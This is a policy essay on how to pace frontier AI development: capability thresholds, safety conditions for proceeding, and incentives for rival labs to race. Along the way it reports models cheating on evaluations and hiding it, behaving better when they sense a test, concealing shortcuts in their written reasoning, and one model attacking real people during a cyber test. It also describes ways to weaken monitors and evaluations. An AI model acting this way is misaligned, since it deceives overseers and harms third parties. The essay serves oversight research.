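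Lawmakers have therefore tended to use compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on developers of frontier models, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill would set it at 10²⁵, and the draft treaty at 10²⁴.

But compute measures an input to training, and better algorithms keep getting more capability out of each operation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Similarly, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5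 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, a model that many people found disappointing. A cap on pretraining compute set between those two amounts would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and for generating training data, but a per-run threshold doesn't count most of that.

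A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can therefore miss some of the strongest models. McCandlish thinks that relying on this threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks its training is more efficient. That makes the recommendation more credible, but the lower threshold would soon become outdated too. The draft treaty cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years, or in about one year if the gains now come twice as fast. Lowering the threshold also covers more small developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

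backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on checking compute. This seems too pessimistic for now. At half their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. They would cost around $300 million and be much harder to hide than the clusters of fewer than 100 chips that worry Scher and colleagues. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, adds that McCandlish spoke only of "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more. Inspectors can still use compute to find a large secret project, but they can't infer from it how capable the resulting model will be.

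### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Read training and validation loss*, an online lesson, gives two examples: a probability of 0.50 produces a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.10 produces a loss of 2.30. The average over a test text of *n* tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

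*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model assigned to the correct first token, *p*₂ to the correct second token, and so on. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*, so log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are the same number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if two tokens were equally likely.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in a post for the company that developers use this number to help set common limits. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models on code from the company's codebase. The middle columns below follow from the formula, assuming natural logarithms.

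| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Not yet reached |

These differences look small for such large changes in ability, but many tokens in a program are easy to guess, so the later gains probably come from the harder tokens, where a model has to work out what the code is meant to do.

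Pachocki favors loss as the measure because he thinks pretraining creates a general predictor, and later training mostly draws out particular abilities from it. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from improving the predictor, and nobody knows in advance which ones will appear. Benchmarks become too easy to track this improvement for long. By GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests of GPT-2's time, whereas researchers have used loss throughout. He also worries that AI could soon make many basic discoveries about pretraining in quick succession, much as it recently did in mathematics. He thinks this could conceivably happen as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

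Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

They may not have long to agree on the first one. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the old rate, getting to 0.70 would take nearly a year and a half. The recent rate is based on only a few models, and Toby Ord is concerned that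 the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders again called for capability limits that rise as safety improves. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) criticizes them for giving no number, deadline or arbiter. The window of 0.68–0.70 is an obvious place for a first limit, but an agreement that took a year to negotiate could easily come too late for it.

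Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his measure. The most practical is that companies can't compare their losses, because they use different test texts and training data. Anthropic's Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, less than half that of OpenAI's best model today, though it was obviously not the better model. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss of 200. The average loss is 1.0 for a model that splits the file into 200 tokens and 0.8 for one that splits it into 250.

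Developers could solve the token problem by measuring loss per byte, which is about 0.29 bits for both models. They would still need a common test text. Microsoft has shown that this can work by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a loss of 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figures because both companies use the same tokens. But a developer that has the text could train on it, so for a binding limit an outside evaluator would have to keep it secret.

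Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve. Part of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach this floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Regulators who spaced their limits evenly could therefore allow a larger jump in ability each time without knowing it.

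Loss also doesn't correspond to any task a regulator cares about, such as finding security flaws. Nor does it reflect improvements developers make after pretraining. Pachocki's own example is step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable but leaves its measured loss unchanged. Most of Kaplan's reply is about this last weakness.

### A capability index

The best-known capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR relied on Anthropic's version of it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method for putting test-takers and tests on the same scale. In a standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

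1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one four points above it 98%. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores.

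Evaluators can compare models without giving every model every test. If one model takes an easy and a medium benchmark, and another takes the medium and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark link all three. This lets evaluators add harder tests as models master the old ones, which they need to do because scores on any test eventually reach a ceiling. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and that no model can honestly score much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

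The scale depends on which benchmarks go into it. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones. The spacing of the scale is also partly a choice, which is one reason METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied so much. A regulator that used an index would need to choose the tests and the statistical assumptions itself. It would also get the score late, because developers can measure it properly only after post-training.

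### Where loss and the index disagree

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. His objection is to using loss as the basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's index, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports:

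| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.88, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5, which scored 137, but could have gone ahead with o3, which scored 149. OpenAI gave o1 and o3 much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, which raised their scores by 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had losses of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

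Stopping GPT-4.5 can be defended. If pretraining determines what later training can draw out, a model with a low loss is dangerous because of what it could become. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, released well after GPT-4.5, had a similar loss, so a limit of 0.88 would probably have stopped GPT-5.5 too. But this doesn't justify allowing o3. OpenAI's models became far more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss hardly changed.

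The relationship between loss and capability has shifted again in 2026. OpenAI's loss has been falling between four and ten times as fast as before, but its index scores haven't accelerated to match. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that researchers disagree on why. A regulator therefore can't simply convert a level of loss into a level of capability.

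Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. A developer normally makes smaller adjustments to the model near the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Training the model on a different objective or testing it on text in an unfamiliar format can have the same effect. None of this reduces the company's sales, because customers don't choose products by their pretraining loss. To lower its index score, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch a lie.

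Kaplan is right that loss is easier to manipulate than an index, but he makes the index sound safer than it is. A company could lower a model's score by testing it with too little computing time or without its usual tools, and then use the model without those restrictions. Kaplan's own comparison shows how much test settings can vary, since he tested Claude models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones. A limit based on an index would have to specify the settings, and evaluators would need enough access to find better ones.

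### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

A company that could no longer improve its predictor would still want a better product. Kaplan expects it to apply very heavy reinforcement learning to a smaller, cheaper base model, or to slip ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

He thinks the result could be less safe than a stronger base model with lighter reinforcement learning. If a task's scoring is flawed, a model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in just one can teach a model to chase scores. Faulty environments contributed to some of the recently reported alignment incidents.

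Kaplan supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. IT之家 gives their misalignment scores, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Misalignment fell as the base model got larger. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well partly because it knew it was being audited. The comparison also doesn't test his main worry. To test that, Anthropic would need to compare a small base model after heavy reinforcement learning with an equally capable large one after light reinforcement learning.

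Pachocki has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI has found that its models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts the problem and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. But he argues that developers can also build monitors from stronger models, which would help them catch specific misconduct such as escaping a test environment. Kaplan's evidence shows that a cap on pretraining alone would leave a dangerous route open, but it is much too weak to show that this route is worse than unlimited pretraining.

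### Combining the measures

| Measure | When a developer knows it | What it fails to capture | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms | Train more efficiently |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the loss look worse |
| Capability index | After post-training | Abilities that no benchmark tests | Test with weak settings |

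Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a measure of the finished model, such as the index. He would also test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in that research. He would have embedded evaluators check the results, and he also supports a waiting period.

The evaluators would have to test unreleased models. In September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 on its index. Fable 5.2, still its strongest released model in early December, scored 179.4. By November another internal model had reached 186.3. A limit that applied only at release would have come at least two months late. These scores also suggest that Kaplan's proposed measure wouldn't spare his own company, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But OpenAI's models might do better in their best settings,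 and Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's strongest internal model.

Tracking how much AI speeds up research would come closest to measuring recursive self-improvement. It is also the hardest measurement to make, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. An estimate that imprecise may be good enough for a periodic review, but companies would dispute any limit that took effect when AI had exactly doubled the pace of research.

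A regulator would also have to decide what happens when the measures disagree. Suppose the limits had been a loss of 0.88 and an index score of 145. The regulator would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3 if crossing either limit were enough, but neither if a model had to cross both. The stricter rule, stopping a model that crosses either limit, makes more sense when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model, although false alarms would sometimes delay developers.

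## How to decide that safety understanding is sufficient

A capability limit determines when a developer should stop. Pacing also requires a rule for when the developer may continue, which the proposals cover in much less detail. For instance, Pachocki's limit on loss would hold until people reach some "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI.

This rule is harder to write because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than good performance is of capability. A model that behaves well may be safe, or the test may have been too weak to bring out the bad behaviour. If evaluators see no failures in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 475 clean runs, the rate could still be about 0.6%. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million, evaluators would need about three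 million clean runs, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

Safety understanding also has no agreed unit of measurement. Companies can measure the resources they put into it. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that safety work took 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July. But that figure doesn't measure how much the researchers learned.

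The developer usually sets the standard. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it judged that the model was still below its early-warning threshold of a twofold speedup. Its best estimate of the speedup was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that 32 of the 100 versions of the calculation came out at two or more. A day after releasing the model as below the threshold, Anthropic told investors the opposite in a filing, which it based on what it expected from future models. For the company's other thresholds, thezvi asks what result would have changed its mind, which is a good question to ask of any safety test.

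### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests do find problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

Clean evaluation results are weaker evidence of safety now that models so often suspect they are being tested. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports. That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed its behavior. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer. Its investigators use interpretability tools to look inside the model during an audit, and a second model scores whether awareness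 of being tested shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Researchers can estimate this by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Alexa Pan collected Anthropic's results for three earlier models:

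| Model | Misaligned behaviour in ordinary audits | With test awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The ordinary audit of Opus 4.6 missed more than half of the problem. The true gap may be wider, because steering doesn't remove all of the model's awareness that it is being tested. In one very unrealistic test, steering reduced the share of cases with signs of this awareness only from 98% to 62%.

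*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a game theory paper, models an owner who tests an agent before deciding whether to deploy it. A misaligned agent that can't tell the test from deployment has a reason to act badly in both, because any decision might be the real one, and acting badly in the test exposes it. An agent that can tell them apart has no such reason to act badly in the test. *When can we trust model evaluations?* concludes from the same problem that evaluators can trust a behavioural test only if they have some other reason to believe the model isn't gaming it.

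A condition based on behaviour should use secret tests written by people outside the company, and the model should have to pass them with its test awareness suppressed as far as possible. Even then, the condition needs support from other kinds of evidence.

### Written reasoning and oversight figures

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out, which a test of behaviour alone can't do. But this works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. For example, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six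 minutes.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts that exploit flaws in the scoring also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with these shortcuts became 61% rarer, but signs of the shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

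If those signs are a fair count of the shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 460. Anyone who judged safety by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. A condition could require every developer to do the same and let evaluators check the training records.

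Monitors also produce statistics, which look like the unit of measurement that safety lacks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well the company oversees its own agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the three measures: how much of the agents' activity the company monitors, how long a review takes, and how often the monitors flag something. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions on a platform where over 30,000 agents were running at once. Its monitors blocked one decision in 47,000. A separate system that reviews selected records afterwards flagged one or two in every 1,000.

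The published rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely catch them. Suppose all of the roughly 21,000 blocked decisions were bad. If the monitors catch 90% of bad decisions, they missed about 2,400. If they catch 10%, they missed about 190,000. The published rate is the same in both cases. False alarms make the rate even harder to interpret, and somebody has to check every flag. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points out that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

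A regulator needs to know the monitors' catch rate. Evaluators can estimate it by planting violations in the agents' work and counting how many the monitors find.

### Interpretability

Interpretability might provide the independent reason for trust that behavioural tests need, because it doesn't rely only on how the model behaves. The most useful evidence comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden, misaligned objective, so they knew the right answer. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

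This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single model and four teams. The teams also used behavioural attacks and searches of the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. And an objective planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. The tools also don't always give consistent results. Pan quotes Anthropic's finding that one method of detecting test awareness in Mythos Preview was noisy and only weakly correlated with another.

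Before a clean audit counts, the auditors should have to find most of the objectives that someone else has planted in altered copies of the same model. A clean audit alone is a poor condition because weak auditors are more likely to find nothing.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument, so that a reviewer can see which claims support the conclusion and what would undermine them. For example, Anthropic presents its argument about Mythos 5.2, which has at least eight main claims, as a list of changes since the previous model. Improvements in capability had weakened two of the claims, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it thought the other evidence was more than sufficient. thezvi agrees for now, but worries that with releases this frequent, the company could excuse each small change until the argument no longer holds.

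A long argument for safety can also be weaker than it looks if its parts rely on the same assumption. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic keeps several separate arguments because behavioural evidence is weaker when models recognise tests. Suppose there are three arguments, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they fail independently, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If they all depend on the model not noticing that it is being observed, they could all miss it one time in ten. An outside reviewer's most valuable job is to find these shared assumptions.

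Reviewers can't do that job without good access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it removed nothing. Still, a condition shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Reviewers should have the same access as embedded evaluators and be free to publish their conclusions. Pachocki also wants people to try to break the safety case by the time a model is first used.

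### A record of few incidents

Unlike every other kind of evidence, incidents show what models do when nobody has planned for it. They can also happen during tests. In July 2026 UK AISI made 122 test runs with seven models on simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one run in twelve, but the testers had switched off the companies' safety filters, so it isn't the rate customers would see.

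Companies and evaluators can disagree about what such an incident means. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the setting isn't real. I expect companies to resist this, so a condition has to define what counts as an incident before one happens.

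A short list of incidents may also reflect poor detection. OpenAI's record, for example, looked better than it was until Hugging Face announced the breach. A new model has no record. Incident counts are therefore most useful as a reason to refuse permission. Any condition that uses them should require that incidents be reported per million runs and that outsiders search the logs.

### A worked example

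A complete condition could combine all of this. The numbers are illustrative. A "serious violation" means attacking a system outside the task, interfering with monitoring, or deceiving evaluators about either.

| Part of the condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Capability level | The model scores 190 or more on an index that a government agency runs, on a scale like Anthropic's. |
| Limits until it passes | The developer may test and correct the model in isolation and use it there for safety research. It may not release the model, use it for other work, or train a more capable one. |
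| Behaviour | The model commits no serious violation in 3,000 secret test runs, with test awareness suppressed as far as possible. |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch at least 292 of 300 planted violations. Training records show no reward or penalty for the content of written reasoning. |
| Interpretability | Auditors find at least nine of ten objectives planted in altered copies, and then find no dangerous objective in the real model. |
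| Safety case | The developer explains how each result could be wrong, and accounts for every serious incident in the past year. |
| Who judges | The agency chooses three outside teams and pays them from a levy on developers. All three must approve, and they publish their reasons. |
| Failure | The limits stay. The developer may apply again only after changing the model or its safeguards, and the teams then write new tests. |

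Anthropic's strongest known internal model scored 186.3 in November, so the condition would apply soon. Catching 292 of 300 planted violations is enough for 95% confidence that the monitors catch more than 95% of similar violations.

The rule about applying again matters because, without it, a developer could keep repeating the test until its model passed. A model that commits a serious violation once in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without one. If its developer could repeat the test 20 times, the chance of passing at least once would be 64%.

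### Could any model pass?

One objection is that nobody could meet such a condition, so it would amount to a halt. Today's models might well fail. Mythos Preview misbehaved in 2.2% of audits when its awareness of being tested was suppressed. At that rate, 3,000 runs would produce about 66 cases of misbehavior. Even if only one in 50 of those were serious, the model would fail about three times out of four.

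But a model could meet this bar. One that commits a serious violation once in 10,000 runs would pass the behavioural part 74% of the time, and one that does so once in 100,000 would pass 97% of the time. UK AISI found that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and it thinks cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. If so, better training could lower the rate.

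The condition also doesn't require a complete understanding of how models work. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog argues that developers can probably "muddle through" without one, because some known technique would reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it did irreversible harm. The planted violations and objectives test that claim directly. If auditors can't find problems their colleagues have hidden, muddling through isn't safe, and the developer should have to wait.

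The objection is stronger over a long period. Carlsmith's calculation implies that a standard nobody can meet for decades may lead to more deaths than it prevents. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't accept the condition even if a model met it. They don't trust methods that work on weaker AI to work on a superintelligence, and tests of today's models can't settle whether those methods would.

### Could someone lower the bar?

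The opposite objection is that whoever sets the bar can always lower it. Companies have given good reason to worry about this. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the charge that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi also sees all the leading companies moving towards running many tests and then making an overall judgement of the results. thezvi finds their decisions reasonable so far, but notes that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

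It helps a lot to decide in advance whether the estimate or the top of its interval has to fall below the threshold. Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 was below its threshold of two, but the top of the interval, 2.28, was above it. A company that decides which number counts after seeing both can choose its verdict, while an agency that had committed to one beforehand would not have that freedom.

The standard can also become weaker without anyone changing it. If the next model is better at recognising tests, or writes down less of its reasoning, the same score is weaker evidence than before. This is why evaluators in the worked example must plant new problems in each new model instead of relying on the catch rate from the last one.

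A government could still weaken the condition under pressure from companies or out of fear of a rival. A law could make that harder by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by applying any lower standard only to models whose training hasn't begun. A developer whose finished model had just failed could not then get it through by lobbying for an easier test.

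## Whether rival companies and countries can hold to a limit

An agency can set a good condition for continuing AI development and still fail if companies or countries expect a rival to ignore it. Each may want everyone to slow down but still have a reason to cheat.

### The incentive to race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pace or to race. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for each company, and higher is better.

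| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pace together than race together, because a joint race is more dangerous and neither gains much on the other. But A does better by racing whatever B does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each.

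A's payoff of 4 for racing alone is based on the assumption that winning is worth the danger. If A thought racing alone was dangerous enough to lower that payoff to 2, A would pace for as long as it expected B to, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. People who disagree about the danger of AI therefore also disagree about how hard it is to cooperate.

The table fits what AI companies have said fairly well. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal, which suggests they would like to pace together. Pacing alone is much less attractive. In a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

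Now suppose each company promises to pace for as long as the other does, and inspectors catch a secret breach with probability *q*, early enough for the other company to speed up too. A company that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, for an average of 4 − 2*q*. Pacing gives 3, so cheating is the better choice only if *q* is below one half.

So inspectors can miss some breaches, as long as they catch the others quickly. If a cheat keeps some of its lead after getting caught, and so gets 2.5 instead of 2, inspectors have to catch more than two thirds of breaches. A fine that lowers the cheat's result from 2 to zero helps a lot, because inspectors then need to catch only a quarter.

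Adding companies makes a limit harder to keep. If six companies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of keeping to the limit, the chance that all six will is only 53%.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic first attempted restraint in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment didn't depend on inspectors or on rivals doing the same.

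Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This matches the reasoning in the table, where a company that expects its rivals to race does better by racing too. But rivals were always likely to race, and a promise to pause does little if the company will withdraw it because of competition.

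Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 replaced the old commitment with a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic can change. It also lets senior executives, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company veto large advances in capability, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every company should have to do. thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

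The plan has produced some safety work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The risk reports also give outsiders something specific to criticise. In May, METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. But if thezvi is right that the policy contains no commitments, Anthropic could publish an inadequate report, accept the criticism and continue training.

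Rodriguez reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A conditional promise can be reasonable, and the companies in the example with inspectors also promise to pace themselves if the others do. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor's release meets the condition, and if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could give them all grounds to relax their requirements. Rodriguez adds that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

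### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. Mathur reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now reassigning more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January.

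Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, says that they rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the delay may not have caused the rise. Still, a company seems to lose less by pacing alone for a few weeks than the table implies. The rise is very weak evidence of how investors would react to a delay of a year.

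Tech Trenches' main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. No outsider saw the original November date, and none will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, saying that it had "recently" put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to its competitors.

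The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic delayed something, because a company that makes false statements to investors can face legal action. It doesn't show how much of the delay was voluntary. Training runs can run late for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished data, and a company could describe such a delay as restraint. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't call for anyone to record which jobs use the new model during the wait, or to publish that record.

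Rivals, like the public, have trouble verifying that a company is holding back. If OpenAI can't confirm Anthropic's restraint, it can't respond to it, so an unverified delay does little to make joint pacing more likely.

### Evaluators inside the companies

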